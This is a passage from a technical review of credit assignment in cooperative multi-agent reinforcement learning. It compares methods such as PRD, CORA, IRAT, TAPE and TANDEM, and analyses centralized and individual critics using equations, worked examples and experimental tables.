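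Lou and colleagues say TAPE's main limitation is that it doesn't learn which agents to link, so a scout and a distant teammate are as likely to share a utility as two soldiers attacking the same enemy. They consider using Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings in few trials, to choose the links, but warn that it might reduce the variety of coalitions and make performance unstable or worse. They leave learning links that adapt during training to future work.

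## The case for choosing who shares with whom

TAPE draws its links at random, although many tasks give some indication of which agents affect one another. A car, for example, has to take account of others approaching the same junction, but not of those on the other side of the city. Partial reward decoupling (PRD), which Freed and colleagues published two years before TAPE, finds such links in tasks where every agent earns its own reward, and drops only the rewards that the agent's current action cannot affect.

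### Whose future an action can change

Let $Q_j(s,a)$ be agent $j$'s expected future reward when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$. The gradient of the summed return for agent $i$ is then

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,\sum_j \big(Q_j(s,a) - b_{ij}(s,a_{-i})\big)\Big].$$

Each pair of agents can have its own baseline $b_{ij}$. Agent $j$ lies outside agent $i$'s relevant set, $R_i$, if agent $i$'s choice makes no difference to what $j$ can expect:

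$$Q_j(s,a_i,a_{-i}) = Q_j(s,a_i',a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every alternative action } a_i'.$$

Setting $b_{ij} = Q_j$ then cancels the term for $j$, and the sum needs to cover only the agents in $R_i$.

The condition applies to future steps as well as the present one. A driver who changes lanes now may cause a crash several seconds later, so the other driver belongs in the relevant set before the cars are close. Later events also depend on how everyone will behave, so the set depends on the team's current policies and can change at every step. Relevance does not have to be mutual. In Freed and colleagues' car factory, the wheel robot must count the assembler's reward even if the assembler can ignore the wheel robot's.

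$Q_j$ is unknown, so the learner has to estimate which agents depend on which. PRD uses a critic with an attention mechanism, which gives each agent's observation and action a weight before combining them into a prediction. If agent $i$'s weight is below a small cut-off when the critic predicts agent $j$'s future reward, the learner leaves $j$'s reward out of agent $i$'s update. The cut-off starts at 0 and rises to 0.01 over the first 15,000 episodes, so training begins with full sharing and the learner drops teammates' rewards only after the critic has had time to learn.

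A small attention weight does not prove that two agents are independent. Attention multiplies the weight by a learned quantity that may be large, and the critic may not yet have learned an effect that exists. If the learner wrongly drops a teammate from an agent's objective, that objective no longer discourages the agent from harming the teammate.

### Selfish, shared and decoupled training

Freed and colleagues compared three versions of actor-critic on navigation tasks, running each version five times. In the selfish version, each agent learned from its own rewards. In the shared version, it learned from the sum of everyone's rewards, and in the decoupled version, from the rewards in its estimated relevant set. They also tested COMA.

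In the paired-agent task, 30 agents form 15 pairs, and each agent earns a reward when its partner gets closer to the partner's own goal. Selfish agents made almost no progress. An agent's own reward depends on how its partner moves, so unless the partner reacts to the agent, that reward is only a baseline and, by the baseline lemma, the selfish gradient averages zero. Decoupled training also keeps just one of the 30 rewards for each agent, because a correct relevant set contains only the partner. But the agent can change its partner's reward by moving, so decoupled training gives it a useful gradient.

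In three further tasks, agents must cross a square without colliding, and the tasks differ in which agents lose points for a collision. In the first, the two agents that collide lose points. In the second, every agent except those two loses points. The third has three teams of eight, and when two teammates collide, the other six members of their team lose points.

The social dilemma has two teams, each with its own goal region. Agents earn rewards for approaching or entering either region, but an agent that enters the other team's region lowers the reward of every member of that team. The goal nearest to an agent is the other team's about half the time.

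| Task | Selfish | Shared | Decoupled | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired agents (30) | Almost no progress | Slower and lower than decoupled | Solved the task | Fastest, but unstable |
| Colliding agents pay (8) | Fastest at first, then collapsed | Level with decoupled, then collapsed | Solved the task | Slowest |
| Everyone else pays (8) | Poor policy | Slightly worse than decoupled | Best | Unstable, failed |
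| Rest of the team pays (24) | Far worse than decoupled | Far worse than decoupled | Best | Poor policy |
| Social dilemma | Very poor policy | Lower peak than decoupled | Best | Poor policy |

Selfish training went wrong most clearly where an agent's action mainly affected another agent's reward. Unlike the teammates' terms that DOP omits, these rewards vary with the agent's action, so selfish training removes the information that the agents need to cooperate.

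Selfish training did better when colliding agents lost points for their own collisions, because their rewards already included much of the harm they did. However, the comparison between the first two collision tasks is not perfectly controlled. Two agents lose points for each collision in the first task and six agents do in the second, so the total penalty changes along with who receives it.

Shared training has the right objective in all five tasks, but its gradients are noisy. Freed and colleagues measured this noise in the paired-agent task by computing shared and decoupled gradients with the same networks, using 100 episodes for each measurement. Late in training, the decoupled gradients had less than a tenth of the variance of the shared ones. A reduction of that size is plausible, because if 30 rewards vary independently and by the same amount, dropping 29 of them cuts the variance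 of the sum to a thirtieth.

COMA takes $\sum_j Q_j$ and subtracts its average over the agent's own actions, so with an exact critic, any $Q_j$ that the agent cannot affect cancels. This contradicts Freed and colleagues' argument that PRD improves on COMA because COMA can remove a teammate's reward only when the agent's action has no effect on the whole team. PRD's advantage is instead that it can learn from the rewards the relevant agents actually collected, while COMA's signal consists entirely of a critic's estimates.

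Their follow-up experiment with eight paired agents supports this explanation. They replaced COMA's advantage with generalized advantage estimation, which combines collected rewards with the critic's predictions of later ones. This version outperformed COMA even though it used only the summed reward and did not divide credit. When they instead gave COMA a separate critic output for each agent's reward, it became highly unstable and failed to learn.

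### Decoupling with PPO

*Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* applies the same idea to MAPPO. The first version of PRD predicted every agent's reward separately for every learner, which could require 576 critic evaluations per step for 24 agents. The new version trains one critic to find the relevant sets and a second to predict the total reward within each set, which takes the second critic only 24 evaluations.

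The PPO version also has a "soft" form with no cut-off. It multiplies each teammate's reward by the attention weight, so agent $i$ learns from $\sum_j w_{ji} r_j$, where $w_{ji}$ is the weight the critic gives agent $i$ when predicting agent $j$'s reward. The proof for PRD does not cover the soft form, because this form shrinks the rewards of relevant teammates too.

Even so, the soft form usually did best. The experiments covered seven tasks, including three battles from a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark, with five runs per method. Soft PRD outperformed MAPPO and COMA on all seven. QMIX beat it on one, where agents must stand on pressure plates to open doors for one another. In the tasks where the experimenters measured gradient noise, PRD tended to avoid the spikes that occurred in MAPPO.

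One test of whether the critic had found the right teammates used a collision task with three teams of eight, in which an agent lost points only for hitting its own teammates. Averaged over 5,000 episodes, the critic's attention weights were substantial only for those teammates. This was a fairly easy test because each agent's input included its team number. The experiments also lack a control that drops the same number of teammates at random, which would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right teammates and how much from summing fewer rewards.

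When the environment gives only a team reward, there are no separate rewards to drop, so another version first divides the team return among the agents in proportion to the critic's average attention to each agent's action, then applies soft PRD to the shares. The attention weights depend on the state but not on the actions, so each agent still learns from the team return, multiplied by a factor that varies with the agent and the situation. This can reduce noise by making smaller updates for agents whose actions seem unimportant, but it doesn't distinguish helpful actions from harmful ones in the same situation. This version also performed consistently well.

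PRD helps little when every agent affects every other, because each agent's relevant set is then the whole team. Its developers found only a modest improvement in a traffic-junction task, and suggest that the cars there interact too closely to separate.

### How CORA divides a team advantage

CORA (Ji, Xu and Wang, 2025) requires only a team reward. It divides the team advantage $A_N$ into shares $A_1,\dots,A_n$, using the advantage $A_C$ of the actions that each coalition $C$ just took. To calculate $A_C$, the original version assumes that agents outside the coalition take a fixed reference action, such as their policy's most likely action. The 2026 revision instead averages over the actions their policies might produce.

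The shares come from a small optimization problem that CORA solves for each step of experience:

$$\min_{A_1,\dots,A_n,\;\epsilon \ge 0}\; \epsilon + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(A_1,\dots,A_n)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i = A_N, \qquad \sum_{i\in C} A_i \ge A_C - \epsilon \;\text{ for every coalition } C.$$

The constraints come from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can divide what it earns so that no subgroup would do better by leaving. The divisions that satisfy these constraints form the $\epsilon$-core.

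In Ji and colleagues' two-agent example, where the separate advantages are 5 and −5 and the joint advantage is −5, the constraints are

$$A_1 + A_2 = -5, \qquad A_1 \ge 5-\epsilon, \qquad A_2 \ge -5-\epsilon.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $-5 \ge -2\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 2.5. At that value the only solution is $A_1 = 2.5$ and $A_2 = -7.5$. The agents' separate advantages add up to 0, 5 more than the team advantage, and the solution lowers each one by half of that difference.

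COMA would not have penalized agent 1 either. Its advantage for an agent equals $A_N$ minus the advantage of the coalition of all other agents, which gives 0 for agent 1 and −10 for agent 2. CORA's constraints imply that an agent's share can exceed its COMA advantage by at most $\epsilon$, and here both shares exceed it by exactly $\epsilon$. CORA therefore gives agent 1 a positive signal instead of a neutral one, and its shares, unlike COMA's advantages, add up to the team advantage. The amount CORA adds to each COMA advantage is not necessarily a baseline, so it can change the expected gradient.

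The variance penalty matters when several divisions satisfy the constraints equally well. Suppose three agents have a joint advantage of 9, but every smaller coalition has an advantage of 0. Giving all 9 to one agent satisfies every constraint with $\epsilon = 0$, although the other two were just as necessary. The penalty selects the equal division of 3 each. Ji and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to 0.01, which is too small to alter the two-agent result.

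They also prove that a small update does not make a promising coalition's joint action less likely. With step size $\alpha$, the action's log-probability rises by at least $\alpha(A_C - \epsilon)$, minus a correction proportional to $\alpha^2$. The proof assumes that each agent's share depends only on its own observation and action. CORA also requires the shares to add up to the team advantage, so the team advantage must be a sum of one such term per agent. The guarantee is therefore exact only in tasks where the agents' actions do not interact, which is where coalitions are least needed. A second proof, for PPO-style updates, avoids this assumption but lets an agent's new policy depend on what its teammates did in the sampled step, which a real policy cannot do.

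### CORA's results and costs

Ji and colleagues began with repeated matrix games in which agents act for ten steps and share the reward that a random table lists for their combination of actions. In the basic version, rewards range from −10 to 20. In a harder version, most cells hold values between −10 and 0, and 5, 10 or 15 cells hold higher rewards, one of which is the best. A team that has settled on one of the lesser high rewards loses reward if only one agent changes its action. CORA learned faster and earned more reward than the baselines in five runs of each game. It also did best in a continuous game in which two agents each choose a number between −5 and 5 and the reward surface has several peaks, 5 to 10 units high.

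The larger tests gave a similar ranking:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, with several agents controlling one body | 5 | CORA best on 4; HAPPO slightly better on 1 |
| StarCraft battles | 5 | CORA had higher win rates than MAPPO and HAPPO on all 5 |
| Football exercises | 3 | CORA had higher returns than the baselines on all 3 |

HAPPO is a form of PPO in which the agents update one after another. Ji and colleagues ran each method eight times in StarCraft and football, and five times with the robots.

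The StarCraft teams had between two and eight agents. One of the maps where CORA did especially well has a team of only two, so there are no coalitions between single agents and the full team. CORA's success there must therefore come from how it combines individual and team advantages.

CORA needs a lot of computation in larger teams. By default, it samples $2^{n-1}-1$ coalitions, about half of all possible coalitions. In StarCraft, it estimates each coalition's value by drawing 64 sets of actions for the other agents and evaluating each set with two critics. For a team of eight marines, this comes to $127 \times 64 \times 2 = 16{,}256$ critic evaluations for each step of experience.

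Smaller samples may be enough. In a game with five agents, Ji and colleagues tried samples of 10, 15, 20 and 25 out of 30 coalitions. Larger samples generally helped, especially early in training, but 10 still gave competitive results. They also prove that, with enough sampled coalitions, the shares satisfy the constraint for a newly drawn coalition with probability at least $1-\delta$, and that the number needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to team size. This guarantee has little practical value for small teams. With $\delta = 0.1$, 95 percent confidence and a constant of 1 in the formula, a team of ten would need about 3,000 samples but has only 1,023 coalitions.

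A simpler critic removes the need to sample teammates' actions. It represents the team's value as the sum of a term for each agent and a term for each pair, so replacing an agent's action with its action probabilities gives the exact average over that agent's behavior. This made CORA more stable in the matrix games. But a critic limited to pairs cannot represent a reward that appears only when three agents act together, as in Ji and colleagues' three-agent example.

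### Individual rewards as a guide

In PRD, the agents' rewards add up to the objective. Designers also use individual rewards that are not part of the objective, to help a team learn when its real reward is rare. A football team that earns 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise has almost nothing to learn from at first, so the designer might add small rewards for keeping the ball and taking good shots. Agents may then pursue these added rewards even when doing so means scoring fewer goals.

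Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) address this in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a method called IRAT, which gives each agent two policies. The individual policy learns from the agent's own reward and chooses its actions during training. The team policy learns from the same episodes but maximizes the team reward, and the agent uses it after training. IRAT penalizes differences between the two policies. Early in training, the penalty mainly pulls the team policy toward the individual one, so that it picks up basic skills. Later, it mainly pulls the individual policy toward the team one, so that the agent explores where the team reward is higher.

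The experiments tested IRAT with helpful, misleading and conflicting individual rewards. In the helpful case, five predators chase two prey. Each predator earns 5 for touching a prey, and the team earns 20 only if at least two predators touch the same one. Training on the individual rewards alone worked fairly well, but training on the team reward alone hardly worked. In the misleading case, each of four agents receives a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark. When the agents discover the first of two landmarks, the penalty suddenly increases because the other landmark is farther away, so they learn to stay where they are. The best of the other methods found one landmark, and IRAT earned more than any of them.

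In the conflicting case, three agents must reach a landmark together, but it is too small for them all to reach without colliding, and their individual rewards penalize collisions. Agents trained only on individual rewards succeeded less often as training went on, because they became better at avoiding one another. IRAT earned a much higher team reward than the other methods, but a lower individual reward than the agents trained only on individual rewards.

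In five-a-side football, with four runs per method, IRAT averaged six goals a game within 5 million steps, while the others needed at least 20 million. Selfish agents improved quickly but began to score less after about 15 million steps. Agents trained only on goals caught up with IRAT only near the end of the 50 million steps. The individual rewards therefore made training much faster but did not lead to a better final team. Agents learned little passing under any method, because dribbling into the box and shooting was enough to beat the built-in opponents.

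### Sharing within subteams

A designer can also divide the agents into fixed groups and share rewards only within each group. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) tested this in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if an agent keeps a river clean. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning. The six agents learned with PPO, and each received the average reward of its group.

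Selfish agents mostly picked apples and left the river dirty, so few apples grew. Two groups of three and three groups of two both earned more than six agents who shared everything. In most runs with full sharing, four agents cleaned and two picked. When split into smaller groups, the six agents tended to settle on two cleaners and four pickers, which was more productive.

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), the same researchers, Radke, Larson and Brecht, trained each agent on a weighted sum of its own reward, the average reward of its pair and the average reward of all six agents, and varied the weights. The table gives the average population reward per episode in eight runs.

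| Own reward | Pair average | Average of all six | Population reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |

Under full sharing, each agent is trained on exactly what the table measures, so no other mixture can have a better optimum. The 33 percent improvement in the second row must therefore come from how the agents learn. With full sharing, an apple is worth one sixth of a point to the agent that picks it. In the second row it is worth one third, which makes it easier for the agent to learn that picking apples earns reward. Fully selfish rewards did worst of all the mixtures tested.

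*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two effects that the best amount of sharing has to balance. An agent that cleans the river earns nothing itself, but it receives part of the reward for the apples its teammates pick, so a larger team makes it more likely that useful preparation brings an immediate reward. However, averaging over more teammates also makes the shared reward nearly the same whatever the agent does. The paper proves that the information in the shared reward falls to zero as the team grows without limit.

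A learner can scale up a vanishing signal, but the noise is still a problem because it shrinks more slowly. If teammates' rewards vary independently, an agent's effect on the average reward falls as $1/n$, while the noise falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

In a four-state game built to show both effects, a single agent achieved 25.2 percent of the best possible reward and a team of two achieved 66.5 percent, while larger teams added little more. However, all agents in the game were on the same team, so increasing the team size also increased the number of agents doing the work. The Cleanup experiments are better evidence about sharing because the number of agents stayed fixed at six.

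Agents in subteams can also learn to cooperate when defecting would earn their team more. In Radke and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, 30 agents meet in pairs, and cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. Agents in five groups of six learned to cooperate even with outsiders. They could see which group a partner belonged to, so helping an outsider reduced their group's reward by 1 with no gain in that encounter. When cooperating raised the partner's reward by only 2, they cooperated with their own group and defected against everyone else. The favorable result thus depended on agents failing to learn the highest-reward policy for their group, and a better learning algorithm might not have produced it.

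In these experiments, the researchers fixed the groups and weights before training. A follow-up, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), proposes a framework that tunes the weights automatically.

### What each method needs to know

| Method | Rewards | What determines the sharing |
|---|---|---|
| PRD | One per agent, adding up to the objective | A learned estimate of whose future reward each action affects |
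| CORA | One for the team | A joint critic's values for combinations of new and usual actions |
| IRAT | One for the team, plus a designed reward for each agent | A schedule that draws each agent's two policies together |
| Subteam sharing | One per agent | Groups and weights that the designer chooses |

PRD has the strongest theoretical support, because its gradient is provably unbiased when the relevant sets are correct. It is a natural choice for delivery vehicles or factory robots whose individual work can be measured. In a StarCraft battle with one team reward, using PRD requires first constructing separate rewards for the agents, and the proof does not cover that step.

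CORA avoids this problem but depends heavily on its critic. To compute the shares, it needs accurate values for many combinations of actions other than the one the team just tried, and an error in one coalition's value can change every agent's credit. Moghaddasi's wildfire replays showed large errors in similar estimates.

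## Does individual credit change what agents are trained to do?

Lyu and colleagues proved in 2021 that individual and centralized critics push agents in the same direction on average. Lou and colleagues instead assume that the type of critic determines how cooperative an agent can become. They describe agents with individual critics as pursuing something narrower than the team's return, and agents with centralized critics as pursuing the return itself. Others share this view of centralized critics. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) attributes the popularity of centralized training to the risk that independent updates converge to suboptimal equilibria.

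### The equal-gradient theorem

An individual critic cannot tell what the teammates have seen or what they are doing. Once it and a centralized critic have both converged, their values are related by

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(h,a) \mid h_i, a_i\,\big].$$

The individual value is the centralized value averaged over everything agent $i$ cannot see. The direction of agent $i$'s update, $\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$, depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$, so it stays fixed during that averaging:

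$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\; Q(h,a)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\;\mathbb{E}[Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i]\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\; Q_i(h_i,a_i)\big].$$

An individual critic averages over teammates' actions while it learns, whereas with a centralized critic the averaging happens across policy updates, each of which uses one combination of those actions.

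The theorem means that a centralized critic will not push agents toward a joint policy that only a central controller could carry out, but also that it cannot, in theory, improve coordination.

The proof compares the critics at the same policies, using episodes those policies generate. It also assumes that the critics have converged to the true values, which Lyu and colleagues call unrealistic. The 2021 version cuts histories to a fixed length so that a stable distribution over them exists. An extended version, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2023), instead uses discounted visit frequencies, which exist for histories of any length.

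The result carries over to signals with baselines. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives COMA's signal by subtracting from the team value its average over the agent's own action, and presents the result as another form of the same gradient. With exact values, MAPPO's expected gradient is the same too, because the rewards in its signal depend on every agent's actions. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* nevertheless classes MAPPO as an independent method because its critic does not take those actions as input.

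### Where the noise goes

Lyu and colleagues also prove that the centralized critic's updates are at least as noisy. Leaving out a constant factor, the extra variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big[Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i\big]\;\|\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\|^2\Big].$$

In Lou and colleagues' two-agent game, when both agents choose actions at random and no baseline is used, the variance of agent A's update is 2.25 with an individual critic and 20.75 with a centralized one. The formula gives exactly this difference of 18.5.

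Part of this noise comes from teammates' actions. In a breakfast game, cereal earns 3 with milk and nothing with vodka. If the teammate picks the drink at random, a centralized critic assigns cereal a value of 3 in some updates and 0 in others, while an individual critic always assigns it 1.5. The rest comes from what teammates have seen. In a guessing game, two agents each see a random bit, and the team earns 10 if both guess the other's bit, loses 10 if neither does, and gets 0 otherwise. Neither agent can do better than chance, and an individual critic assigns every guess a value of 0. The centralized critic takes both bits as input, so its values vary between 10, 0 and −10, with a variance of 50.

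A centralized critic adds noise when the policy learns from its values. People often expect less noise because the critic itself is easier to train. "Cereal with milk" always earns 3, so a centralized critic learns that value after a few tries, whereas an individual critic has to average over many breakfasts. Lyu and colleagues agree that the centralized critic's values are more stable while it learns.

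A critic that covers only some teammates falls between an individual critic and a fully centralized one. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that critics restricted to the relevant agents give updates with less total variance than fully centralized critics, if both are unbiased.

*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) seems to point the other way. It studies teams in which the learner controls only some of the agents. Critics that also received the histories of the uncontrolled teammates matched or beat critics with less information in a coordination game and in Stag Hunt, and the paper argues that their estimates have lower variance on average. This need not conflict with Lyu and colleagues' theorem, which applies when the critic's value is the training signal. If the signal is instead the sampled return minus the critic's value, a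 critic with more information can predict more of the return, which usually leaves less noise in the signal.

### Critics that see only the state

The theorem does not cover critics that see the true state of the world but not the agents' histories, as COMA's original critic did.

Lyu and colleagues work out the error in the two-agent tiger problem. When the agents listen, each gets a clue that is right 85 percent of the time. The team's reward is −2 for listening, 20 if both agents open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors. Suppose the agents always listen twice and then open the door that seems safer, choosing at random if the clues conflict.

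At the start, listening has a value of −16.175 for this team. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more has a value of about 17.9, because they will then almost certainly open the safe door. (The paper gives 19.93, which leaves out the penalty for the extra listening.) A state-only critic assigns listening a value of −18.175 in both cases, because its input doesn't include how often the team has listened or what the agents heard.

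Such errors can bias the expected gradient, and Lyu and colleagues prove that there is then no general bound or guarantee of convergence. Even if a state-only critic is unbiased, its updates are at least as noisy as those from a centralized critic that sees histories. A critic that sees both the histories and the state is unbiased, but has the noisiest updates of the three unbiased types.

### What the experiments found

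Lyu and colleagues found little difference between individual and centralized critics in most tasks when both used histories. They generally ran each method 20 times.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Go Together, Merge, Predator and Prey, Small Box Pushing, StarCraft | About equal |
| Capture Target | The centralized critic fell behind as the grid grew to 12×12 |
| Find Treasure, Cross, Antipodal | Some runs with the centralized critic failed to reach the best solution reliably |
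| Two-agent tiger problem, Cleaner | The individual critic did better |
| Move Box | Both settled for a reward of 10 when 100 was available |

In the tiger problem, agents with the centralized critic stopped listening and both opened the same door on the first step, which earns −15 on average. In Cleaner, two agents earn rewards for visiting new parts of a maze and should split up, but with the centralized critic both took the longer path. Lyu and colleagues attribute both results to noisy updates. When a teammate's policy keeps shifting, plans that depend on good timing rarely succeed, so the agents learn safer ones.

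The experiments do not isolate noise as the cause. In Capture Target, a larger grid makes teammates' observations more varied, but it also gives the centralized critic more to learn. Move Box is a clearer test of the theorem. Two agents must work together to push a box to either a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100, and the centralized critic did not help them choose the far one. The two kinds of critic also failed similarly in the Climb Game, a matrix game with heavy penalties for miscoordination.

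The 2023 experiments add critics that see the state. In Move Box, agents trained with the state-only critic did reach the far target, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that the critic's bias happened to push them out of the poorer solution. In a recycling task where robots must estimate each other's battery levels to collect large items together, the robots did not learn to do so with any of the critics. When Lyu and colleagues tested COMA with different critics in StarCraft, the state-only version performed best in most battles. A StarCraft unit's current view is usually enough to act on, so ignoring its history does little harm, and the state is a compact input.

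Practical results therefore depend on a second trade-off, between steady policy updates and accurate critics. Individual critics give the steadiest updates once they are accurate, but they are the hardest to train because the returns they predict change whenever a teammate's policy does. Lyu and colleagues often favor a critic with both histories and state because its estimates tend to be more accurate in practice, even though its updates are the noisiest in theory.

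### One critic with two views

Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, try to get the benefits of both kinds of critic. Their method, published in October 2026, builds on MAPPO and trains one critic that it evaluates twice at every step, once with the full state and once with everything agent $i$ cannot observe hidden. This produces a global advantage $A^G$ and a local advantage $A^L$, and the agent learns from a mixture:

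$$A = \chi A^G + (1-\chi)A^L, \qquad \chi = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(0,\,-A^G A^L)}{m}\right),$$

where $m$ measures how much the products $A^G A^L$ vary in the batch. If the two advantages agree on whether the action was good, $\chi$ is 0 and the agent uses the local one. If they disagree, the global advantage gains weight.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested TANDEM and six other methods, including MAPPO and COMA, on nine versions of three tasks: finding targets with short-range sensors, sampling a field with noisy sensors, and fighting wildfires while agents come and go. TANDEM had the best average return on eight of the nine versions. In the larger target-finding task, it scored 6.91 and MAPPO scored 5.48.

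It is less clear that mixing the local and global advantages caused the gains. In that task, a version that always used the global advantage scored 9.10. In one wildfire task, using only the local advantage lowered the return from the full method's 290.1 to 272.6, but using only the global advantage gave 288.0, which was not significantly different from the full method's return. In two control tasks, both views contained the same information and $\chi$ stayed at 0, yet TANDEM beat MAPPO by 41.16 to 39.19 and by 48.00 to 42.40. TANDEM's critic has a different architecture from MAPPO's, and Saleh Abadi and colleagues leave a comparison with matched architectures to future work. They also trained each policy only once, so their significance tests cover variation between test episodes but not between training runs.

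Mixing the two advantages can also change the expected gradient, even if each advantage alone gives the right one, because the mixing weight depends on the advantages and therefore on the agent's action.

### The two-agent game in small steps

The equal-gradient theorem bears directly on Lou and colleagues' example against individual critics. Let $p$ be the probability that A takes $a_0$, and $q$ the probability that B does. The team's expected reward is

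$$J = 2pq - 4p(1-q) - (1-p)q = 7pq - 4p - q,$$

and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 7q-4, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 7p-1.$$

A's individual critic assigns $a_0$ a value of $6q-4$ and $a_1$ a value of $-q$, a difference of $7q-4$. A centralized critic includes all four rewards, but A's expected update weights them by how often B takes each action, so the difference is again $7q-4$. When both agents choose at random, the slopes are −0.5 for A and 2.5 for B under either critic. DOP's weighted sum gives the same slopes.

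A therefore starts by moving away from $a_0$, but B moves toward it five times as fast. The table shows both agents when each changes its probability by 0.02 times its slope, capping the probability at 1.

| Step | A's probability of $a_0$ | B's probability of $a_0$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.550 | −0.62 |
| 2 | 0.487 | 0.599 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 0.519 | 0.746 | −0.11 |
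| 10 | 0.720 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

By the third step, B takes $a_0$ with probability above 4/7, so $a_0$ is now the better action for A too. The team reaches the best outcome, worth 2, and would do so with exact critics of either kind.

The two slopes add up to $7(p+q)-5$. The sum $p+q$ therefore keeps growing if it starts above 5/7 and keeps shrinking if it starts below. With very small steps, about three quarters of all starting points lead to the best outcome and nearly all the others to $(a_1,a_1)$, worth 0. Individual critics do not increase the share of starting points that lead to $(a_1,a_1)$.

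The reward of −1 comes from the greedy step. After a second greedy step, A would take $a_0$ and B would take $a_1$, which earns −4. The agents would then alternate between the two mismatched outcomes forever. If the team went back to small steps after the first greedy step, it would still reach the best outcome, because $p+q$ would be 1.

### What a link to a teammate adds

In TAPE, an agent's coalition utility is its own aristocrat utility plus those of the teammates it is linked to. Lou and colleagues expect this to make agents care about one another. However, the baseline lemma implies that the added terms contribute nothing to the expected gradient, a conclusion the paper does not draw.

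With the other actions fixed, teammate $j$'s aristocrat utility $U_j$ averages zero over $j$'s own policy, because it is a value minus its own average. Agent $i$'s action is one of those fixed actions, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\,U_j\big] = \mathbb{E}_{h,\,a_{-j}}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\underbrace{\sum_x \pi_j(x\mid h_j)\,U_j\big(h,(x,a_{-j})\big)}_{=\,0}\Big] = 0.$$

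This holds for any critic, accurate or not, and for any pattern of links drawn independently of the actions. It also holds if the agents share network parameters, because each of these cross terms is separately zero. But it requires the agents to choose their actions independently given their histories, so it fails for downstream agents that see earlier actions.

The argument is even shorter for the weighted-sum critic in stochastic TAPE, because a teammate's term is an ordinary baseline for agent $i$. Lou and colleagues use this reasoning in deriving their update to drop the average subtracted within each teammate's utility. It would also let them drop the rest of that utility.

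The two-agent game confirms the result. These are A's updates to $p$ when both agents choose at random.

| Signal for A | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Own utility, weighted-sum critic | −0.5 | 0 |
| Own utility plus B's, weighted-sum critic | −0.5 | 6.25 |
| Own utility, exact centralized critic | −0.5 | 12.25 |
| Own utility plus B's, exact centralized critic | −0.5 | 55.25 |

With the exact critic, B's utility depends on what A does. When B takes $a_0$, its utility is 3 if A also takes $a_0$ and −0.5 if A takes $a_1$. When B takes $a_1$, the corresponding utilities are −3 and 0.5. The effects cancel on average, so this dependence adds only noise.

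Agent A's utility comes from the whole team's return, including later rewards, so A still gets credit for helping agent B, and the link adds nothing.

### How the noise could still matter

TAPE outperformed DOP in Lou and colleagues' experiments. If that improvement is real, it must come from something other than a change in the average gradient at a given set of policies.

One possible cause is chance variation in finite batches. With the weighted-sum critic and a link to B, a batch of 32 episodes moves A toward $a_0$ about 11 percent of the time, although the average update moves it away. Without the link, this never happens. These chance updates can move a team from the region that leads to $(a_1,a_1)$ into the region that leads to the best outcome, or back again.

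The optimizer may turn noise into a more systematic effect. In the matrix games, Lou and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's recent average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. Without links, A's gradient is always −0.5 and B's is always 2.5. Adam rescales both to size 1, so A moves toward $a_1$ as fast as B moves toward $a_0$. If the agents count each other's utilities and update after every episode, both agents' gradients have a typical size of about 2.55, and Adam rescales their averages to −0.20 for A and 0.98 for B. The links slow A's move in the wrong direction by a factor of five and hardly affect B. This helps the team here without giving either agent more incentive to raise the other's utility, and the effect weakens as batches grow.

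The added terms cancel on average for any critic, even a bad one. Critic error can still matter indirectly, because noisy updates change which policies the team tries and therefore which episodes the critic learns from. The cancellation can also fail if the agents reuse episodes from older policies without correction, although stochastic TAPE updates its policies only with new episodes.

The remaining explanation is exploration, which Lou and colleagues themselves give for the value of varied updates. To separate its effect from that of cooperation, they could replace each linked utility with random noise of the same size, or with the same teammate's utility from an unrelated episode. If performance stayed the same, the links would be working as noise.

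### Why masking is different

The zero-mean result does not apply to deterministic TAPE, which masks unlinked teammates' values before they enter the mixing network $f$. Agent $i$'s gradient over a batch of situations $s$ is

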